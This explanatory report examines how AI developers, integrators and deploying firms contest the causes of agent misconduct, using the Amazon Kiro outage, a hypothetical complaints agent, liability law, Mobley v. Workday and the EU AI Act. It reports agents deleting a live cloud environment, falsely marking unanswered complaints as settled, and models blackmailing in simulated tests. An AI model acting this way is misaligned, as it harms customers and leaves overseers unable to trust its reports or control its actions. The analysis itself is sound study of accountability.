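# How developers and deploying firms contest the cause of AI misconduct

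## Who disagrees about what when an AI system misbehaves?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that uses tools to carry out tasks such as sending email, editing code, issuing refunds or changing a database. Companies now give agents real work, and some of it goes wrong. Someone then has to name the cause, and the answer affects who pays for the damage, whose product looks unsafe and what regulators look at next. The organisations that know most about the incident usually have a financial stake in that answer.

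Up to four parties can be involved in a single act by an AI system. The developer trains the model or builds the AI product. An integrator builds an application or agent on another firm's model. The deployer uses the system in its own work or services and sets the system's tasks, permissions and targets. The user makes the request or receives the result, and may be an employee of the deployer or a member of the public. One firm can fill several of these roles.

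### Three causes for one incident

In a hypothetical case, an energy supplier puts an AI agent on its complaints desk and gives it a target of closing 95% of complaints within a day. In its third week, the agent closes 600 unanswered complaints, including some from customers with no heating, and marks each one as settled with the customer.

The supplier might blame misalignment, which means a trained tendency to pursue ends or use means that the developer and the user did not intend. Perhaps training rewarded the model when tasks looked finished, so it learned to make them look that way and would do the same at any other firm. The developer might reply with an incentive explanation, that the system did what the deployer's goals, metrics or instructions rewarded. The supplier counted closed complaints, so the agent closed them, and a human clerk under the same target might have done no better.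 The fault might also be a configuration error, which means that people set up permissions, prompts, tools or isolation wrongly and this led to the harm. For example, the agent's email tool might have lost its connection, and somebody might have let the agent close complaints with no reply on file.

All three explanations fit the facts so far. A diagnosis is a claim about which of these causes produced the incident and how much each contributed.

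Misalignment is the hardest of the three to establish. It is a real possibility, since Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found frontier models taking harmful actions in simulated scenarios that involved blackmail and corporate espionage. But confusion can also lead to a bad act, and *Model Incrimination*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the premise that behaviour alone cannot show which was the cause. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We may be flying blind’*, reports a common source of confusion that Amazon's scientists found: agents that reason for too long without checking the actual state of a system build up false assumptions about it, and then issue commands based on them. Such an agent may be a bad product without having a wrong aim, so showing that an AI caused an incident does not show that it was misaligned. People who argue about incidents often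 conflate the two claims.

### What each party stands to gain

Legal rules differ between countries and have exceptions, but the direction of each party's interest is fairly stable.

| Party | If the cause is misalignment | If the cause is the deployer's incentives | If the cause is configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | **Liability:** faces claims over its product. **Reputation:** every customer with the same model starts to worry. **Regulation:** pressure for tests before release. | **Liability:** moves to the customer. **Reputation:** the model looks obedient. **Regulation:** attention moves to how firms use AI. | **Liability:** mostly moves away, unless its defaults invited the mistake. **Reputation:** little harm. **Regulation:** little change. |
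| Integrator | **Liability:** may pass claims up to the developer. **Reputation:** shares the damage. **Regulation:** pressure to vet models. | **Liability:** moves to the customer. **Reputation:** largely safe. **Regulation:** attention moves to users of AI. | **Liability:** exposed if it chose the settings. **Reputation:** the product looks badly built. **Regulation:** pressure for safer defaults. |
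| Deployer | **Liability:** can present itself as the buyer of a faulty product. **Reputation:** partly spared, though it chose the tool. **Regulation:** falls on suppliers. | **Liability:** stays put. **Reputation:** its management looks responsible. **Regulation:** scrutiny of its targets and oversight. | **Liability:** stays put. **Reputation:** modest harm, since settings are easy to fix. **Regulation:** pressure for better internal controls. |
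| User (as employee) | Largely in the clear on all three. | Can say that the target came from above. | May carry the personal blame. |

Configuration error is a comfortable explanation for almost everyone with power in the matter, because it implies that the model and management's goals are sound and only a setting was wrong. Firms probably give this explanation often, whether or not it is correct. Sometimes it will be correct, because people do set permissions badly.

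### Amazon and Kiro

Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had played a part in a 13-hour interruption the previous December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, these people said that engineers let Kiro make certain changes and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set of cloud resources on which a service runs. Amazon employees also described a second disruption involving another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. One senior AWS employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

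Amazon replied the next day, attributing the interruption to user error in access controls and denying that AI was the cause. It said that only one service had failed, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon also called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, which corrects the location but leaves the employees' claim of another disruption largely intact.

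The two accounts of what happened in December conflict less than the headlines did. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper itself reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the operator's permissions, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Quite possibly, everyone involved would accept that an engineer had too much access, that the agent inherited it and deleted something live, and that nobody else had to sign off.

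The dispute is over which of those links to call the cause. Amazon argued that a misconfigured role could have led to the same issue with any developer tool or manual action. The outage couldn't have happened without the excessive access, but Amazon's argument doesn't address how likely it was. An engineer with the same access might have responded to the same fault by changing one setting. If Kiro deletes live environments more often than engineers with the same access do, its behaviour also contributed. The Decoder reports that Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but its public statement gave no figures to support this.

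Amazon's claim that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action can be partly checked against Kiro's manuals. As of May 2026, the desktop version started in a mode in which, according to Kiro's *Autopilot*, the agent edits files and makes design decisions "without asking for approval at each step". According to Kiro's *Privacy and security*, the agent does need approval for each command it runs on the computer, unless the customer has put that command on a trusted list. The manual for the command-line version, in a copy from March 2026, lists only the tool for reading files as trusted by default. Amazon's claim is therefore too broad for file edits but probably right for the deletion, because deleting cloud resources would normally take a command. However, these manuals all postdate the outage, and Amazon did not say in its statement whether the engineer approved the deletion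 or had switched the prompts off.

An approval prompt lets the engineer decide whether to go ahead, while an access limit blocks both the engineer and any tool acting with the engineer's permissions. After the December event, Amazon made peer review, which brings in a second engineer, mandatory for production access. That remedy fits Amazon's diagnosis, but it would be just as sensible if the agent had behaved recklessly.

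### The interests behind the Kiro diagnoses

Amazon both sold and used Kiro, which gave it conflicting interests in explaining the outage. It had a strong reason to clear the tool, because customers pay a monthly fee for it, as Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes. It also had some reason to blame Kiro, because the alternative was to admit that its engineer had too much access and that its rules let the engineer use that access alone. Amazon chose to make that admission rather than blame Kiro.

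The admission did Amazon little damage. It concerned a spending tool in one region of mainland China, while GeekWire put AWS's revenue for the latest quarter at $35.6 billion and Amazon's planned capital spending for the year at $200 billion, much of it for AI. The explanation also matched Kiro's manual, in which AWS gives customers "full responsibility" for setting up the list of trusted commands carefully. A vendor that wants customers to accept that responsibility can hardly blame the agent after an outage of its own.

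The company that developed the model behind Kiro, probably Anthropic, stayed out of the argument. A March 2026 copy of Kiro's *Model selection* lists four models, all Anthropic's Claude. By August, the product also ran models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and others, according to *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026). Amazon was therefore probably both an integrator and a deployer in December, with an outside developer it could have blamed. It did not say which model was running, and blaming the model would have meant telling customers that Kiro was built on something unsafe.

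The unnamed employees may also have had interests at stake. Amazon's leadership had set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI coding tools weekly and was tracking adoption, according to Engadget's coverage of the Kiro case. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company had also cut roughly 30,000 corporate jobs in two rounds since October. An engineer who resented the target or the layoffs, or who feared being blamed for "user error", would gain from a story about a reckless tool. Nothing public shows that these sources had such a motive.

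A diagnosis is partisan if it comes from a party that gains by it, or from someone that party pays, but it may still be correct. Here, the reporting that Amazon attacked supports the central fact in Amazon's defence, that the access was too broad and the checks too few. That agreement is more informative than what either side calls the "cause".

Neither side's public case rested on an incentive explanation, although one is easy to construct from the 80% goal, since staff under pressure to use the agent may supervise it less. There is later evidence that usage metrics changed behaviour at Amazon. Some employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb an internal leaderboard called KiroRank, which Amazon shut down on 29 May 2026. The company told Lichtenberg that the leaderboard was a beta version and that only some employees used it. This isn't evidence of what the engineer was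 thinking in December, but it does show that incentives can change how people use an agent without any change in the agent itself.

The Financial Times report, as other outlets describe it, did not claim that Kiro was misaligned in the strict sense either. Few public disputes so far have been directly about whether to blame a misaligned model or a customer's bad incentives. Most, like this one, are about permissions, misuse and human error.

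A similar argument broke out in March 2026 over failures of Amazon's retail website. According to the Financial Times, which Roytburg writes saw both versions, an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and somebody deleted the reference before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon answered that only one incident involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". The same statement said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. On an ordinary reading, the tool's bad advice is part of the cause. Amazon seems to have used "cause" to mean what it could best repair, the systems that let one engineer's error spread. Engineers who write postmortems (written accounts of an incident and its causes) have good reason to look for that kind of cause, but readers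 outside the company will take it as a guide to who was responsible, which it does poorly.

### Tests that could separate the causes

Three basic tests would do better than statements to the press:

- Replay the incident: run the same model version many times with the same inputs, tools and permissions, and count how often the harmful act recurs.
- Swap the model: give a different model the same job in the same setting, and see whether it does the same thing.
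- Change the instructions or targets: take away the suspected pressure, leave the rest alone, and see whether the act disappears.

Each test needs records and access that one party usually controls. In the complaints case, if four other models also close unanswered complaints under the 95% target, and all of them stop when the target is removed, the incentive explanation looks strong. If only the original model does it, and continues without the target, training looks like the more likely cause.

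Aditya and Gerson, working in the AI safety research programme MATS, have tried this kind of test on invented office scenarios. In one, a model had to improve a funding pitch for a company in Myanmar and came across a legal review showing that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance. Kimi K2.5 added a warning for investors, or otherwise blew the whistle, in 65% of runs, while DeepSeek v3.2 never did, so the choice of model mattered a great deal. The set-up mattered too, since Kimi's rate fell to zero when mundane text replaced the surveillance material. The rate fell to 35% when the researchers removed only the ethically loaded content, and to about 3% only after they removed several suspected motives together.

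Some causes had a measurable effect only after others were removed. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the whistleblowing rate from 18% to 13% once several other motives were gone. Whistleblowing is not the kind of harm Amazon was arguing about, and Aditya and Gerson warn that it can be hard to know what an edit to a prompt actually changes. Still, it is hard to divide blame into shares when the measured effect of one cause depends on which others are present. In the Kiro case, a narrower role would have prevented the outage, and a more cautious agent might have prevented it too. If so, the broad role and the agent's lack of caution could each count as fully necessary, and their shares would add up to more than 100%.

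Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, treat an incident as a chain of causes. Training and design predispose an agent to fail, its tools and instructions set off the failure, and an error in the agent's observation, understanding, decision or action comes last. They count excessive tool access as one possible cause among several. They also accept that some causes fit two categories. For example, a reward function is part of the system, but it encodes a goal that comes from the task. They advise using whichever category points to a useful repair. That works well among engineers who share an employer, but less well between two companies that each want the other to make the repair and pay for it.

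Amazon reported no test of this kind in its statement on the December outage. A replay could help check Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the same problem. Engineers could rebuild the environment in isolation with the old permissions, give the same task to Kiro a few dozen times and to some human colleagues, and count the deletions.

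## How does liability law reward blaming the other party?

Amazon said no customer had asked about the Kiro outage, so the cause it named didn't affect its legal liability. In the energy supplier's case, the cause could affect who is liable. Suppose some customers whose complaints the agent closed had no heating for a week in January. Pipes burst, homes flooded and a few elderly people went to hospital. The customers' losses come to $10 million, and they can sue the supplier, the developer or both.

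### Careless firms and defective products

In the United States, claimants would probably plead negligence against both the developer and the deploying firm, and product liability against the developer. Negligence is carelessness that injures someone. The California Legislature's analysis *AB 316* restates the state's general rule that everyone is responsible for injuries that come from their "want of ordinary care or skill". The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonable firm would have done, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. Proving causation usually means showing both that the harm would not have happened without the failure and that harm of that general sort was foreseeable.

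The customers can easily make a case against the supplier. It gave an agent the power to close complaints, set a target that favoured closing them, and didn't notice the problem for more than two weeks. The case against the developer is harder because the customers have to show that a reasonable developer would have found the tendency in testing, and would then have trained it out or told its buyers.

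Product liability depends more on the product than on the firm's conduct. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Many US courts use the test in the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The alternative here might be a different training reward, or a built-in check that stops the agent from marking a complaint as settled when it has sent no reply. Swapping in rival models could provide evidence of a safer design, since one evidently exists if they leave the unanswered complaints open.

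A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a risk. The claimant must show that the risk was foreseeable, that the instructions or warnings were inadequate, and that better ones would have prevented the harm. Testimony from a supplier that never read the manual is weak evidence that better warnings would have made a difference.

An American court might not treat an AI agent as a product. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, finds that US jurisdictions have typically classed standalone software as a service, though this may be starting to change. Product liability rules also generally cover only injury and damage to property other than the product itself, so a deployer that has only lost money usually has to sue under its contract.

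### The facts each side needs

The developer wants the court to find that the supplier misused the agent, modified it, or bought it for one purpose and used it for another. Misuse helps only if the developer could not reasonably have foreseen it, which is harder to argue because companies often set targets for complaints desks. Modification is a stronger argument. If the supplier fine-tuned the model, rewrote its instructions or switched off a confirmation step, the defect may not have existed when the product left the developer. The developer can also argue that an agent sold for drafting replies may never have been fit to close cases. If none of these arguments clears the developer, the 95% target still counts as someone else's carelessness, which can reduce the developer's share of liability.

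The supplier, by contrast, wants to show that the product had a hidden defect and that it used the product as directed. It would help if the supplier had tested the agent on a few thousand old complaints and seen nothing wrong. Its case would be stronger still if it could prove that the developer had already seen the same behaviour at another customer and had not disclosed it, because then the developer could have foreseen harm that the supplier had no way to see.

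A verdict based on any of these findings can settle who pays without fully establishing what caused the misconduct. A jury can hold a developer liable for an inadequate warning without deciding whether the model had learned a wrong aim or was confused. It can also find the supplier careless even if no one has tested whether the agent behaves better when the target is removed.

A developer can change these facts in its favor particularly easily by publishing warnings. Developers report how their models misbehave in tests, as Anthropic did with its simulated blackmail scenarios. Suppose this developer's documentation had said that the model sometimes reports a task as finished after a tool fails. The supplier could have read that before it deployed the agent, so the harm would have been foreseeable to the supplier too. A reasonable supplier would then have checked a sample of closed cases each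 day, or required that a message be sent before any case was closed. This supplier did neither, so it would have been careless. The developer could also use the warning to answer a claim that it failed to warn.

A warning does not fully protect the developer. Under the Restatement, it does not excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer, and a warning buried in a very long document may not be adequate. The warning also proves that the developer knew of the problem, and the supplier will ask why the developer kept selling the agent for complaints desks. Still, a developer that knows of a problem is probably safer publishing it than hiding it, since a concealed test result looks terrible if it comes out at trial. The worrying case is a developer that decides not to run the test. Courts can ask what it should have known, but it is hard to prove what the test would have shown.

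### Splitting a $10 million loss

Under comparative fault, the court or jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), which Haykel describes as the first US jury verdict against a carmaker over an Autopilot-related crash, the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on the driver. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish, and did not divide them with the driver. A developer's knowledge can therefore matter more than its percentage of fault.

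How much a party pays for a given percentage of fault depends on the liability rule. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the claimants may collect the full amount from either party, and a party that has paid more than its share can seek the excess from the other through a contribution claim. The table compares findings of 30% and 50% against the developer for the $10 million loss. All figures are in millions of dollars and exclude legal costs.

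| Rule and circumstances | Developer 30%, deployer 70% | Developer 50%, deployer 50% | What the lower share saves the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, both can pay | Developer 3, deployer 7 | Developer 5, deployer 5 | 2 |
| Several liability, deployer has only 1 | Developer 3, deployer 1, customers go without 6 | Developer 5, deployer 1, customers go without 4 | 2 |
| Joint and several liability, both can pay | Developer 3, deployer 7, after contribution | Developer 5, deployer 5, after contribution | 2 |
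| Joint and several liability, deployer has only 1 | Developer 9, deployer 1 | Developer 9, deployer 1 | 0 |
| Deployer pays the customers in full, and a contract caps its claim on the developer at 0.4 | Developer 0.4, deployer 9.6 | Developer 0.4, deployer 9.6 | 0 |

Liability law does reward blaming the other party when liability is several and both firms are solvent. Each percentage point of fault is worth $100,000, and whatever one firm saves, the other pays. If the 20 points are in doubt, either firm has good reason to spend heavily on experts who will attribute the misconduct to the other.

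The customers also have a financial stake in which cause is accepted. If the supplier is nearly broke and liability is several, they recover $4 million when the developer carries 30% and $6 million when it carries 50%. They will therefore argue that the model was defective, even if they privately blame the supplier's targets.

Joint and several liability protects the customers, but when both firms can pay, it does little to reduce the dispute between them. The customers might collect $10 million from the developer, which would then sue the supplier for a contribution of $7 million or $5 million. The same $2 million difference would depend on the same evidence. This claim may be decided in private arbitration, so nobody else learns the outcome.

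If the supplier has only $1 million, however, joint liability makes the developer pay $9 million whether its share of the blame is 30%, 50% or any other percentage up to 90%. The developer then has no reason to spend money on reducing its share within that range. But it has a very strong reason to argue that it bears no responsibility at all, because that finding would save it the whole $9 million.

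The incentive to blame the other party also depends on the contribution rule, which sets how liable parties split the damages. The Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act of 1955, a model law that a number of US states adopted, splits them equally, regardless of relative fault. Under that rule, two firms liable for $10 million pay $5 million each, and neither gains from proving that the other was more at fault.

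Systems that mix joint and several liability can sharpen the dispute. California's Civil Code section 1431.2 keeps joint liability for economic losses such as repairs and medical bills, but limits each defendant's liability for pain and distress to its own share. Texas makes a defendant jointly liable only if its share of the blame exceeds 50%. If damages are $10 million and the supplier sharing the blame can pay only $1 million, a Texas developer would owe $5 million at 50% and $9 million at 51%. No method of diagnosing an AI incident is anywhere near precise enough to justify that one-point distinction.

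In the last row of the table, the developer has given the supplier an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse it for claims that other people bring. The indemnity covers customer claims that result from faults in the model, up to the previous twelve months' fees, here $400,000. The contract applies the same cap to everything else the supplier might claim from the developer. The customers sue only the supplier, since it is the firm they know, and it pays them in full. Without the contract, the supplier could recover $3 million or $5 million from the developer, but with the contract it recovers $400,000 in either case.

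A cap like this makes the percentages nearly irrelevant between the two firms unless the supplier can escape it, which would gain the supplier another $2.6 million at 30% or $4.6 million at 50%. Contracts often exempt deliberate wrongdoing from their caps, and California's Civil Code section 1668 makes terms unenforceable if they would excuse a firm from its own fraud or wilful injury. The supplier therefore has reason to accuse the developer of knowingly concealing a problem, even when an ordinary defect is the more natural explanation. The cap also does not bind the customers. If they sue the developer directly and win $5 million, the developer cannot use the contract as a defence against them, although the supplier may have promised to reimburse it.

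### California's ban on blaming the AI

Either firm might also blame the agent itself, arguing that it acted on its own, that no person chose what it did, and that no person should pay. California barred that argument with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 and codified as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not assert that the AI caused it autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a simple guardrail that will keep working as the technology changes.

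Under the section, a defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and can still present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". According to the California Legislature analysis, Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence. The developer and the deployer lose the one excuse they could have shared, but they can still blame each other. For example, the text easily allows a developer to argue that the deployer could have foreseen the harm because the developer had published a warning.

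The banned argument may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. A defendant cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but the section expressly allows evidence about foreseeability, including evidence that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. A jury might hear the two as much the same. A deployer can avoid the ban more easily by describing the agent's behaviour as the developer's fault, which keeps the argument within comparative fault.

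Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, objects that when agents from three companies interact, AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence. All three lose it under the plain wording, since each developed, modified or used AI. But she is right more broadly that the section has no rule for dividing damages among them. Without a record of the agents' interactions, a court has little basis for creating one.

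### Strict liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The directive settles whether software is a product, which American courts are still arguing over. A late draft of its recitals, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, counts software as a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The rules exempt free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity.

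Liability is strict, so an injured person need not show that anyone was careless. They must still show damage, a defect and a causal link, though new rules on evidence give them some help. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings protect a developer less here than in American negligence law, because under the recitals a developer cannot make a defective product safe by attaching a warning to it. The developer can still argue that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, a defence with obvious appeal in a dispute over misalignment. Member states may restrict that defence.

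Under Article 12, if two or more "economic operators", such as a developer and an integrator, are liable for the same damage, the injured person can hold them jointly and severally liable. Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage. In the heating case, the developer of a defective agent could not reduce the customers' compensation by pointing to the 95% target. It would have to pay them and then pursue the supplier under national law. Both rules were already in the 1985 directive, but the new one clearly extends them to software.

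The dispute between the firms should therefore matter less to the injured customer. The firms can continue it afterwards, with one unusual exception: an integrator cannot recover from a small company that supplied a defective software component if the integrator waived that right by contract. The directive does not protect larger developers in this way, so their position against an integrator depends on national law and the contract.

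The directive also imposes little liability on deployers. A company that only uses an agent is not a manufacturer, so customers seeking compensation from it must generally prove fault under national law. If the company substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control, however, it counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Developers therefore have good reason to describe fine-tuning and heavy customisation as substantial modification, while deployers benefit from calling the same work ordinary use.

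Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used purely for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. An energy supplier that lost customers over the affair could not recover that loss under the directive and would have to claim under its contract, subject to the cap.

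### Mobley v. Workday

In San Francisco, Derek Mobley has sued Workday, a business software company, rather than the employers that used its hiring software. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs with those employers and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. The case rests on anti-discrimination statutes, so the tort rules on defects and shares of liability do not apply directly, but the argument over responsibility is much the same.

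Workday argued that it is a software vendor and that the statutes regulate employers. The federal judge Rita Lin (2024) rejected this argument at an early stage of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, meaning someone who acts on the employer's behalf. Workday could therefore be liable as its customers' agent if they had delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interview. Lin asked the company's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically black colleges, without the employers' knowledge. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew what was happening. Lin concluded that, without agency liability, it appeared that nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

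Lin found no adequate basis for treating Workday as an employment agency, and she dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that the tools disadvantaged protected groups whether or not anyone intended it.

The agency theory depends on how much the software decides. Lin relied on allegations that it does more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way", and on Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". But the Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* quotes the company as saying that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". A vendor gains from advertising that its product makes decisions, but once someone sues, it gains from describing the product as a passive tool.

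In June 2026 Judge Lin made it harder for Workday to shift responsibility to its customers. She rejected the company's argument that its liability as an agent under California's employment law must depend on whether its customers are liable, Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. If the allegations are proven, Workday will be directly liable for its own part in the hiring process. In an order reported in July, she refused to let the company take the federal age claims to the appeals court before trial, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

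The dispute has since moved to whether the applicants can sue together. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed a collective claim for age discrimination because the applicants had plausibly shown that one unified policy affected everyone in the collective, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026, the applicants asked to proceed as a class on a larger scale, arguing that individual suits would be unrealistic given their cost and complexity, according to Hoff (2026) in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*.

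Workday answered on 10 November 2026. It argued that each customer configures and uses the platform differently, that employers make their own decisions, and that nobody has shown that its tools evaluated most of the applications, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). It also argued that the named applicants had not shown that Workday made hiring decisions on its customers' behalf, as Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports. Lin has not yet ruled on the request to break up the age group and is due to hold a hearing on the wider class in March 2027. No court has found that the tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do.

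The argument about configuration may well be at least partly true. Workday has more than 11,500 customers, and it says most of them never used one of the three features in dispute. But the argument could help Workday far more than by reducing its share of fault by a few percentage points. If Lin accepts it for the age group, 15,000 people would have to start again with individual claims, which the applicants say few could afford. Workday points to employers' settings and decisions, but those employers are not defendants, so they don't have to respond, and Workday has little reason to name them.

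## What does the EU AI Act give providers and deployers to dispute?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets out separate duties for providers and deployers in advance, whereas in *Mobley* a court has to work out after the event what a software vendor and its customers each owed to job applicants. A "provider" is the firm that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, usually the developer or an integrator. Regulators can fine either the provider or the deployer even if nobody sues.

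The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Almost none of these duties apply yet, so most of the disputes described here are still to come. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for products, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

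### The duties side by side

Article 16 sets out the provider's duties, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16* reproduces many of them. The deployer's duties are in Article 26, and the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces that article in full.

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Meets the technical requirements, passes a conformity assessment, registers the system and affixes the CE mark | Tells workers and their representatives if it will use the system on them |
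| Instructions for use | Writes them | Follows them |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent, trained people with the authority to do so |
| Data | Checks the quality of the training data | Checks that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging and keeps the logs it controls | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
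| Signs of a risk | Corrects, withdraws or recalls the system | Tells the provider and the authorities, and suspends use |
| Serious incident | Reports it to the authorities and investigates | Informs the provider first, then the authorities |

Each side depends on the other to meet its own duties, so each can blame the other for a failure. A provider can write strict instructions, such as requiring a trained recruiter to review every ranking. A deployer that reviews one ranking in twenty has then broken Article 26, regardless of what the agent did. The deployer can answer that nobody could follow the instruction at the volumes the provider advertised, so the provider designed the oversight badly.

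A deployer must suspend use of a system when it has reason to think that using the system *in accordance with the instructions* may create a risk. By suspending use on this ground, the deployer in effect claims that it followed the instructions and that the fault lies with the product.

### How a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties in three situations, which the European Commission's *Article 25* sets out:

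- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of another system, such as a general-purpose agent, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system. The Act expressly allows a contract to allocate the duties differently only in cases of rebranding.

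A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A developer that no longer wants to be treated as the provider therefore benefits from having planned for very little customisation.

The original provider still has to help the new one by handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. But the duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A well-drafted exclusion could thus relieve a developer of both the provider's role and any duty under this provision to help the new provider, which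 would have to document the failure modes of a model it did not train.

The firm might be able to get around this through a separate paragraph of Article 25, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. That paragraph has no exception for developers that have clearly excluded the use. However, a developer that has forbidden the use is unlikely to have signed such an agreement, and the firm would be asking for one after the harm.

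### An agent that ranks job applicants

Suppose in 2028 a hotel chain with 2,000 staff and a turnover of €200 million uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants. A manager tells the agent to favour people who are likely to stay for five years. After four months, a recruiter notices that the agent has ranked nearly every applicant over 55 in the bottom tenth. The developer, which built both the agent and the model behind it, says its terms of service forbid use in hiring. But its sales page lists HR departments among the agent's users.

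The dispute depends on the agent's intended purpose, which determines whether the developer sold a high-risk system or the hotel chain created one. Under the Act, the intended purpose is based on what the provider has stated. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists the relevant material as the instructions for use, sales and promotional material, other statements and the technical documentation.

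The sales page is a serious problem for the developer. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) reports that the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on classification call an exclusion in the terms of service "insufficient" where the overall presentation promotes high-risk uses. Even without the sales page, the draft would treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that many general-purpose providers mention HR and recruitment in their marketing, and thinks the standard for a valid exclusion may be high.

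The developer can reply that reasonably foreseeable misuse is not, by itself, part of a system's intended purpose, as Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes. Anyone could have predicted that some customer would use a general-purpose agent to rank applicants, but that does not mean the developer intended it. If the developer had repeated the exclusion in its contracts, instructions and advertising, it would probably win.

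The table shows what would follow, assuming the developer has a turnover of €20 billion. It also includes a variant in which an integrator built the agent on the developer's model and sold it for hiring. The fines are the maximum for breaches of the high-risk duties.

| Finding | Who reports, investigates and corrects | Maximum fines |
|---|---|---|
| The developer did not consistently exclude hiring | Developer, as provider | Developer €600 million, hotel chain €15 million |
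| The developer clearly excluded hiring, and the hotel chain repurposed the agent | Hotel chain, as provider | Hotel chain €15 million, developer nothing |
| An integrator sold the agent for hiring | Integrator, as provider | Integrator according to its turnover, hotel chain €15 million |

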